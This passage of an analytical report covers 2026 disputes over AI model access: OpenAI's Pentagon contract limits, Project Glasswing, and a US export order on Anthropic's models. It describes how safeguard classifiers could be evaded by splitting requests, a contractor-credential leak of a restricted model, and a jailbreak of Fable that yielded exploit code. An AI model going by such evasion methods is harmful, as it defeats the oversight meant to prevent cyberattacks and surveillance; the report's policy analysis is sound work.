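| No use by the Pentagon's intelligence agencies (added in March) | Yes | Nobody |
| Deployment only in the cloud | Yes | Nobody |

The weapons clause applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy is Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase does not require a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. Anthropic wanted a ban that would apply regardless of Department policy.

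The original surveillance clause lists the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, an executive order and Pentagon directives, all of which already bind the government. It also forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but adds "as consistent with these authorities". *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) reports two criticisms of the clause. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that words like "unconstrained" do not amount to a complete prohibition and are "designed to allow optionality for leadership". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, said that every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years came with a legal memo asserting compliance with these same authorities.

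Repeating the law in a contract still has some value because it gives OpenAI grounds to terminate if the government breaks the law, even when the people under surveillance never find out and so cannot sue. But OpenAI would have to learn of the violation and then argue, against the government's lawyers, that the law had been broken.

OpenAI also says the contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes cannot loosen its limits. The published wording supports this only in part. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09, but in a sentence about testing weapons systems before deployment. The clause on human control refers to law and policy without a date, and a court could easily read that as including later versions. An unpublished part of the contract may settle this.

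The March 2 amendment did more. The original text mentioned only "private information", and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this left a gap for data such as location and web-browsing records. The government can lawfully buy such records from companies. The new language prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. This is the clearest case of OpenAI obtaining a promise that the law did not already require, and it covers the legal gap that worried Anthropic.

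The amendment has weaknesses too. An analyst who collects Americans' data while pursuing a foreign target could say that the surveillance was not "intentional". The first new sentence also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which the government might read as permitting any surveillance the law permits. The exclusion of the intelligence agencies is firmer, if the contract contains it. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, told Fortune (2026) that the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency would each need a separate contract modification. But the two sentences OpenAI published as the new language do not include this exclusion, and OpenAI says only that the department "affirmed" it.

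### What OpenAI can see and stop on a classified system

Amodei dismissed OpenAI's technical safeguards almost at once. In a February 27 memo to Anthropic's staff, which The Information later published, he called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying as "just straight up lies". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted these remarks from the government's evidence.

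In a LinkedIn post quoted by Glover, Mulligan argued that the critics wrongly treated one usage-policy clause as the only obstacle to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. She said the Pentagon told OpenAI to build the model however it wanted and "refuse whatever requests you want", so long as it did not try to govern military operations through a usage policy. She added that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses. OpenAI also criticised unnamed developers for weakening their guardrails and relying mainly on usage policies.

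That was largely true of Anthropic, which had stricter terms but could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

OpenAI's classifiers could probably catch an explicit request to compile files on American journalists. But many requests give no sign of whether they are legal. For example, an analyst might upload a million phone-location records and ask which phones were near the same two buildings on the same nights. The request looks the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to people in Ohio, and a classifier cannot determine whether a court has approved the search. An analyst could also divide the job into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI's cleared staff might notice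 the pattern, but only if they had access to the material, and they could not lawfully describe it to executives who lack the right clearance.

The restriction to the cloud offers limited protection. It prevents a drone from carrying its own copy of the model, but Glover reports that an unnamed source told The Verge that much of the work before a strike, such as identifying and tracking targets, happens in the cloud, and that mass surveillance requires the cloud. The restriction helps mainly by allowing OpenAI to apply its safeguards to the military's requests.

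Mulligan is right that if OpenAI detected a forbidden use, a technical block would have advantages over a contract term. It would take effect immediately, and OpenAI would not have to prove a breach first. But OpenAI has agreed to allow "all lawful purposes", and the Pentagon could complain if the model refused something the department considered lawful. The published clauses do not establish whether the block or the "all lawful purposes" term would prevail. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safeguards in its own description of the deal, but that phrase does not appear in the contract language it quotes. The section of the February 27 amendment headed "System Oversight" may answer the question, but the government redacted all of it before releasing the document.

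Another document from the same lawsuit casts doubt on Mulligan's account of what the Pentagon wanted. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that a version of the contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was the department's draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within a day, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Even on OpenAI's account, the department asked for changes to how the model behaves. A developer that relies on refusals for control would have lost much of it by accepting.

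The Pentagon's case against Anthropic suggests that OpenAI could also be designated a supply-chain risk. Michael was wrong that Anthropic could alter Claude during an operation, but OpenAI says publicly that it can update its safeguards while the Pentagon is using its models. So under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of the 2018 law, OpenAI looks easier to designate than Anthropic was. The Pentagon has shown no sign of wanting to designate OpenAI, but it might if OpenAI blocked something important. Designation would not make OpenAI's model perform the forbidden task, and the Pentagon would look for another supplier.

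### Other military suppliers

After Anthropic's refusal, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both agreed to deploy their models on classified networks, The Intercept reports. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, each had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. Hegseth's January memorandum implies that both accepted "any lawful use" terms. But by September the government had not released their classified-network contracts, which would show whether they obtained limits like OpenAI's.

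Developers had been loosening their own rules well before this dispute. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. In 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. When Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, he was exaggerating slightly at most.

### The clause for civilian agencies

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed similar terms for the agencies it buys for. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies. These terms would have overridden conflicting commercial terms, including those of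 a developer that sold through a contractor and never signed the government's contract.

The draft included an exception under which no one had to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a refusal that the developer had trained into the model would have survived. A separate filter enforcing the same policy, such as one of OpenAI's classifiers, might have had to be removed. The draft also let an agency and a contractor negotiate different licence terms for a particular order, so a supplier with enough bargaining power might have kept some of its restrictions.

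GSA dropped the "any lawful" licence after industry objected. The June version limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. In late September GSA issued the final clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its purchasing regulations that can take effect before formal rulemaking. The clause came into force on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes many changes from the June version, but no return to the "any lawful" licence. Contractors must also tell the government within seven days if a change materially weakens a model's guardrails.

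The final clause still lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. It also overrides a contractor's terms of service where the two conflict, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). But the licence is limited to each contract's purposes, so a usage policy will conflict with it less often. GSA therefore does not share the Pentagon's standard demand for "any lawful use".

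### What a refusal achieves when rivals will supply

If several developers can do the same job, one refusal rarely prevents it. Four developers held the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts. If each independently refused a particular use with probability 0.8, which is surely too high, all four would refuse with probability 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, and the Pentagon would still find a willing supplier 59% of the time. At a refusal rate of 0.5, it would find one 94% of the time. But refusals are not really independent. Seeing what happened to Anthropic may make other developers less willing to refuse, while a public refusal can make it harder for the next company to accept.

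A refusal can delay the military, which has to test a replacement and connect it to its systems. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9 that ChatGPT was coming to the Pentagon's internal platform. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work on August 31, after months of security testing. The approval came 203 days after the announcement. This is only a rough guide to how long replacing Claude would take, because the project began before the ban and did not replace Claude on classified networks. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude suggests a similar timescale. US Central Command was still using Claude to help identify targets in Iran in March, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept.

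This kind of delay mostly affects uses that Anthropic did not object to. The public record does not show that the Pentagon was about to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so it is unknown whether Anthropic's refusal delayed either use, or for how long.

The refusal also hurt OpenAI. Glover reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300% in the days after the announcement and that Claude replaced it for a while as the most popular app in the United States. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and consumer hardware work, resigned on March 7. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". None of this harmed the Pentagon directly, but it gives the next developer a reason to ask for better terms.

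Anthropic's refusal probably had its largest effect on OpenAI's contract. The refusal had made the gap in surveillance law public, so critics knew what to look for when OpenAI published its clauses. Within days Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI obtained the new language on purchased data. OpenAI says the department had always shared its commitment on domestic surveillance and that the amendment only made this explicit. Even so, the Pentagon signed a restriction on lawful surveillance three days after banning Anthropic, which had insisted on one.

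OpenAI defends supplying the Pentagon by arguing that the military needs good AI and will be safer with a developer that stays involved. If Anthropic refuses because its model is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and a less careful rival supplies a model with the same faults, the refusal protects nobody on the battlefield. This is a serious argument for staying involved if the developer's safeguards would hold against a customer determined to get around them. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's would, because the oversight terms are redacted.

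Developers would have more bargaining power if they refused the same terms together. OpenAI took a small step in that direction by asking the Pentagon to offer its terms to every developer. Competitors that agree to turn away a customer could violate antitrust law, but they may lawfully lobby the government together. Much of the industry objected to GSA's draft, and GSA dropped the "any lawful" licence within about three months. The companies also objected to many other provisions, including a ban on foreign AI components, so it is hard to know how much the licence itself mattered to them.

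## Project Glasswing: restricted access through chosen partners

On April 7, 2026, less than six weeks after the ban in the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had no plans to release generally. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws in important software.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at breaking into computers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had within weeks found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of FFmpeg, a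 widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user account. It found nearly all of these flaws without human steering.

Attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw, and Mythos Preview's skill at this came from its general ability in coding and reasoning, so Anthropic could hardly remove the skill for attackers and keep it for defenders. It could have sold the model with filters that block dangerous requests, but it did not yet have filters it trusted and wanted to try new ones on a less capable model first. In the meantime, it wanted defenders to repair as much as they could before other developers caught up. In June, it expected many of those developers to catch up within 6 to 12 months.

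The danger from Mythos Preview was real, though its frightening reputation was also good publicity for Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit development, the step of turning a known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*.

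### Partners and terms

Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners. Nine were technology companies: Apple, Microsoft, Google, AWS, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, most of which it did not name. It offered up to $100 million in free usage. After that, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced.

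Partners used the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they never held the weights. Anthropic expected them to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs without the source code, and run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weak points. It asked them to share what they learned where they could.

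The announcement listed these purposes but no forbidden uses specific to the programme. Such a list would have been hard to enforce with filters, because penetration testers need the model to attack systems, and the requests look much the same whether or not the system's owner has agreed. Anthropic relied mainly on choosing organisations that would attack only systems they had permission to attack.

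### The contractor incident

An outside group bypassed this restriction on its first day. Its members, who met in a private forum on the chat service Discord, told Bloomberg that they had obtained Mythos Preview on April 7, according to Tech Brew (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that they reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor doing evaluation work for Anthropic. The Next Web described the weakness as a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls of a vendor with access.

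Bloomberg published the story on April 21, after seeing screenshots and a live demonstration. By then the group had used the model regularly for two weeks and still had access. Bloomberg's source said that nobody had used the model for cybersecurity work. The demonstration is good evidence of access, but it does not show what else the members did with the model, and anyone who had attacked a system would have had good reason not to tell a reporter.

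Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The phrase "a report" suggests that Anthropic learned of the access from outside. According to VKTR, as of late April Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut the group off, or whether the group had used the model's offensive abilities. A developer that hosts its own model ought to be able to tell from its records, if it kept them, whether the group used those abilities.

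David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was that a Discord group had got access to it. His explanation does not quite fit, because the group came in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, a problem Anthropic would have had even without partners. But he was right that each new partner adds people who could let someone else in.

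### How the trusted group grows

Suppose that each of 50 partners gives access to 40 of its staff and to 10 people at each of two suppliers. Then 3,000 people have access, and 1,000 of them work for companies that Anthropic may never have assessed. Suppose also that each person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking access, perhaps by lending a password or losing a laptop. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's formula again gives the chance of at least one leak in a year, which is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26. These numbers are only illustrative.

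| Who has access | People | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 partners, staff only | 2,000 | 18% |
| 50 partners and their suppliers | 3,000 | 26% |
| 200 partners and their suppliers | 12,000 | 70% |
| 200 partners, at most 25 people each | 5,000 | 39% |

A developer that wants to help more defenders can therefore offset part of the added risk by limiting how many people at each one have access. But leaks are not independent, since a supplier with poor security may work for a dozen partners and expose all their accounts at once.

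Anthropic can close a leaked account, so the damage depends largely on how soon it notices the leak. The Discord group had access for at least two weeks.

### The government and the partner list

A source told Axios in April that the National Security Agency (NSA) was one of the partners Anthropic had not named. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before. Two sources said the agency was using Mythos Preview, and one said use of the model was spreading within the department.

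Later evidence supports the account that intelligence agencies had the model. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who said that the agencies had tested their systems with Mythos through Project Glasswing. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had told a June hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The official said instead that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time.

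It is unclear what else the NSA did with Mythos. Other organisations mostly used it to scan their own systems, but the NSA also spies on foreign ones. Anthropic's January terms for the Pentagon's partners had permitted offensive cyber operations. If the NSA ran Mythos the way the Pentagon ran Claude Gov, Anthropic could not read the agency's prompts.

Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in April to discuss the government's use of Mythos and Anthropic's wider plans. Both sides called the meeting productive. Axios reported that by the end of the month, White House staff were drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply-chain label and adopt Mythos. At the same time, the White House was trying to keep other organisations from getting it.

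The Wall Street Journal reported on April 29 that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, for a total of about 120. An administration official confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg that night (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). The White House objected on grounds of both security and computing capacity. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. If so, each new partner would compete with the NSA for use of the model. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). It did not deny the opposition, and said it was having "collaborative conversations with the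 government on bringing additional parties in".

Five weeks later Anthropic added about 150 organisations, twice as many as the White House had reportedly opposed. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with the US government, among others, so the White House more likely agreed to it after having a say than failed to stop it. The public record does not show whether officials removed anyone from the list. The opposition probably delayed the new partners' access. It also gave the government influence over a private company's choice of customers without a formal order, while Anthropic badly wanted the supply-chain label lifted.

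The new partners were based in more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that ENISA lost access within weeks, when a US export order shut down some versions of Mythos, but that early partners such as Cisco kept the Preview.

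### Did defenders get a head start?

A partner programme is meant to give defenders time, and this one has helped them find flaws. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser within weeks of the launch. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic said in October that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. It rated more than 33,000 of them high or critical in severity, and thought the true number was at least five times higher because only some partners had answered its survey.

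However, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, analyzed the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks the flaws it reports. Poireault (2026) gives Garrity's results as of early November in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. After removing duplicates and withdrawn reports, Garrity counted 5,276 genuine flaws, of which only 217 (about 4%) were marked as fixed. Only 15 of those fixes had come since September.

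The ledger understates what the programme has achieved. Mozilla alone had patched more flaws by April than the whole ledger listed as fixed in November, so the ledger must omit many of the fixes partners make to their own products. The low figure mostly reflects open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, while large companies can assign paid engineers to the work.

Those volunteers also have to identify false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By November 6 he had analysed 34 of them, found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low in severity. Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand, and it sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything.

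Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. He takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated, but it could equally mean that defenders fixed the vulnerabilities before attackers could exploit them.

Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" when it announced a new programme for infrastructure and open-source software on October 8. Early access seems to have helped companies that could act on what they found. For many open-source projects, it has so far produced a long list of repairs to make, and a similar model from a less careful developer could find the same flaws before they are fixed.

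### Who chooses the defenders

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls Glasswing a "differential access program", meaning that some users get an ability before others do. In April, Anthropic chose who came first, and its list favoured large American technology companies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, could offer their customers something that competitors outside the programme could not. Tech Brew pointed out that the Discord group had Mythos before the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency did. A newsletter from the data-services company HaystackID said that defenders outside the programme face the same threats without access to the tool.

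Apple, Google and Microsoft write software that billions of people use, so repairing it also protects people outside the project. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The number of people who depend on large suppliers is a good reason to start with them, but it doesn't explain why a company with a commercial interest in the result should choose the partners. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for the work.

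Restricted access can leak, but a general release with weak filters would be easier to misuse because attackers would not need to find a careless contractor. Anthropic also knows which organisation each account belongs to, which makes it easier to investigate misuse and withdraw access. This advantage shrinks as the list of partners grows, and it helps little if an outsider can use a contractor's account for two weeks before anyone at Anthropic notices.

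Despite Altman's remark, OpenAI took a similar approach. By June it was testing a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with selected partners, according to Analytics Insight. A second programme helps defenders whom Anthropic has turned away and makes Anthropic's choice of partners matter less, but it also gives impostors another place to apply.

### From a partner list to access tiers

From August 21, Anthropic let business customers have a newer version of the model, Mythos 5, scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers could not use the model directly or ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can prompt a model directly and try to steer it. Providing only the scan results seems a sensible compromise, although a list of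 flaws is also useful to an attacker who submits somebody else's code.

On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens Claude's cybersecurity filters for users the company has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now divides those users into three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | No default limit |
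| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Up to 75 per organisation |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 per organisation |

Glasswing's members move to Specialized Access. Every tier forbids extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. An organisation needs separate approval to do security work for its customers, and those customers may not prompt the model. An outside testing firm must apply in its own name. These rules address the growth of the trusted group fairly directly, because a partner can no longer extend its own access to a supplier.

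How much the filters block depends heavily on the user's access tier. The Hacker News reports a test of 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, a model on general sale. For ordinary users, the filters blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks for Defense Access users and none for Red Team Access users. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. For users in that tier, Anthropic depends almost entirely on having approved the right people and on spotting misuse afterwards.

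Anthropic asks applicants for evidence such as professional certifications or test reports. But for several required security measures, including background checks and company-controlled devices, an organisation only has to attest that they are in place. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety, though some customers are exempt and may use the programme with no data retention.

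The government is now also routinely involved in admissions. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", and warns that this makes reviews take longer. It is unclear from the published rules whether officials can reject an applicant, but in practice Anthropic would find it hard to admit an organisation over their objection.

The newest version came out in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, this version is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, but with different safeguards. In April Anthropic restricted access to the model itself, whereas it now restricts access to the version with fewer filters. An ordinary customer who got past Fable's filters would therefore have much of what Glasswing's members must apply for.

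## The June 2026 export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government acted on this worry on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic first put a model of this class on general sale. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every user within hours, and Fable did not return until July 1. Anthropic had wanted to sell Fable widely, so the government overrode the company by stopping a use it allowed. During the Pentagon dispute, officials had complained that Anthropic might switch Claude off, but the Commerce Department relied on Anthropic's ability to do so.

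### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers flagged requests instead, and the user gets a notice. At the launch on June 9, Anthropic estimated that this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing.

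Fable's safety therefore depended on its safeguards. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a prompting method that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said it probably could not prevent all such jailbreaks. It hoped to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect them through monitoring before anyone used them at scale.

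### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing, had joined Glasswing at the start. Exactly how the government learned of the researchers' findings is disputed. According to S&P Global (2026), a congresswoman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said of the order, "It wasn't based on a phone call."

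David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, gave the government's account of what happened next, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused, putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved it before its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both accounts could be true if Amazon's report changed officials' minds.

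The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Anthropic obeyed but complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, that he had given no specific details of the security concern. By Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers spent the next two weeks in almost daily talks with officials.

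On June 26, Lutnick relaxed the order to let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100 US institutions as recipients, including large companies and government agencies, though some reports described them as a small group of cybersecurity firms. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

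### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. BIS administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It normally publishes a rule that tells every exporter which items need a licence, but it can also impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it a private "is informed" letter. BIS had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter.

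Exports usually cross a border, but the "deemed export" rule also covers sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals inside the United States. If a chip company in Texas shows controlled designs to an engineer from India who is in the country on a work visa, the law treats the designs as exported to India. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or permanent residents. Lutnick covered both kinds of export by requiring a licence before Anthropic transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

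Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American. *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique by the think tank R Street, points out that people open accounts on such services with an email address and a form that does not ask for nationality. Software can easily disguise a user's location, and even an accurate location would not identify a foreign engineer in a San Francisco office. Many people also reach Claude through another company's product, so Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' staff as well. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that a company could break the rule if its internal software passed a foreign employee's request to the model.

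Switching the models off for everyone was the only safe way for Anthropic to comply. The order took effect immediately, which left no time to build an identity check or apply for licences. Even a good check would have left many violations. If Fable had had, say, 100 million foreign users and the check had wrongly admitted one in a thousand, Anthropic would have made 100,000 unlicensed exports and could have faced criminal penalties.

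### Did the law cover access to a hosted model?

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16. In it, Lutnick cited two main authorities. The first was a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, on exports that may serve military intelligence in listed countries such as Russia and China. The second was a provision of the 2018 Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power.

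Neither fits the order well. The regulation concerns certain countries, whereas the order covered a French nurse as much as a Russian intelligence officer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. A larger difficulty is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model, only answers to the requests they send. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might mean by "export", and they lead to very different controls.

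| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anthropic's foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never get the weights |
| Particular dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain those answers | Lutnick's letter covered whole models |
| Any access to the running model | Every foreign user | Export rules have not normally covered remote use of software |

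Only the broadest of these readings supports the order as Lutnick wrote it, and that reading has the weakest legal basis. Under the regulations, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

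The government could reply that a rival with access to a model can copy its abilities through distillation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. This is a reasonable policy argument, but as a legal argument it conflicts with the treatment of ordinary software. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that the risk of distillation likewise should not make a chatbot's answers count as a release.

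Other lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* called the government's case "persuasive", because an agency that fears a dangerous export should stop it first and settle the technical merits later. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* said Commerce sends "is informed" letters fairly regularly, but called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, unlike the supply-chain designation.

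Two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler told a hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one. That did not answer the question about public notice.

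The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, a week before the controls ended. Anthropic acted on the order without waiting for a court to rule. It had only a weekend to respond, faced a threat of prosecution and depended on the government's goodwill for its business, so even a legally doubtful order was enough to make it act.

### How serious was the bypass?

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The company said the vulnerabilities Fable found were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including the company's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the one exploit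 demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

Anthropic had an interest in this result. But Amazon and the government took part in the review, so a false account would have been risky, and officials have published no technical evidence against it. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards the department had judged inadequate. For the Amazon technique, Anthropic's version is much better supported.

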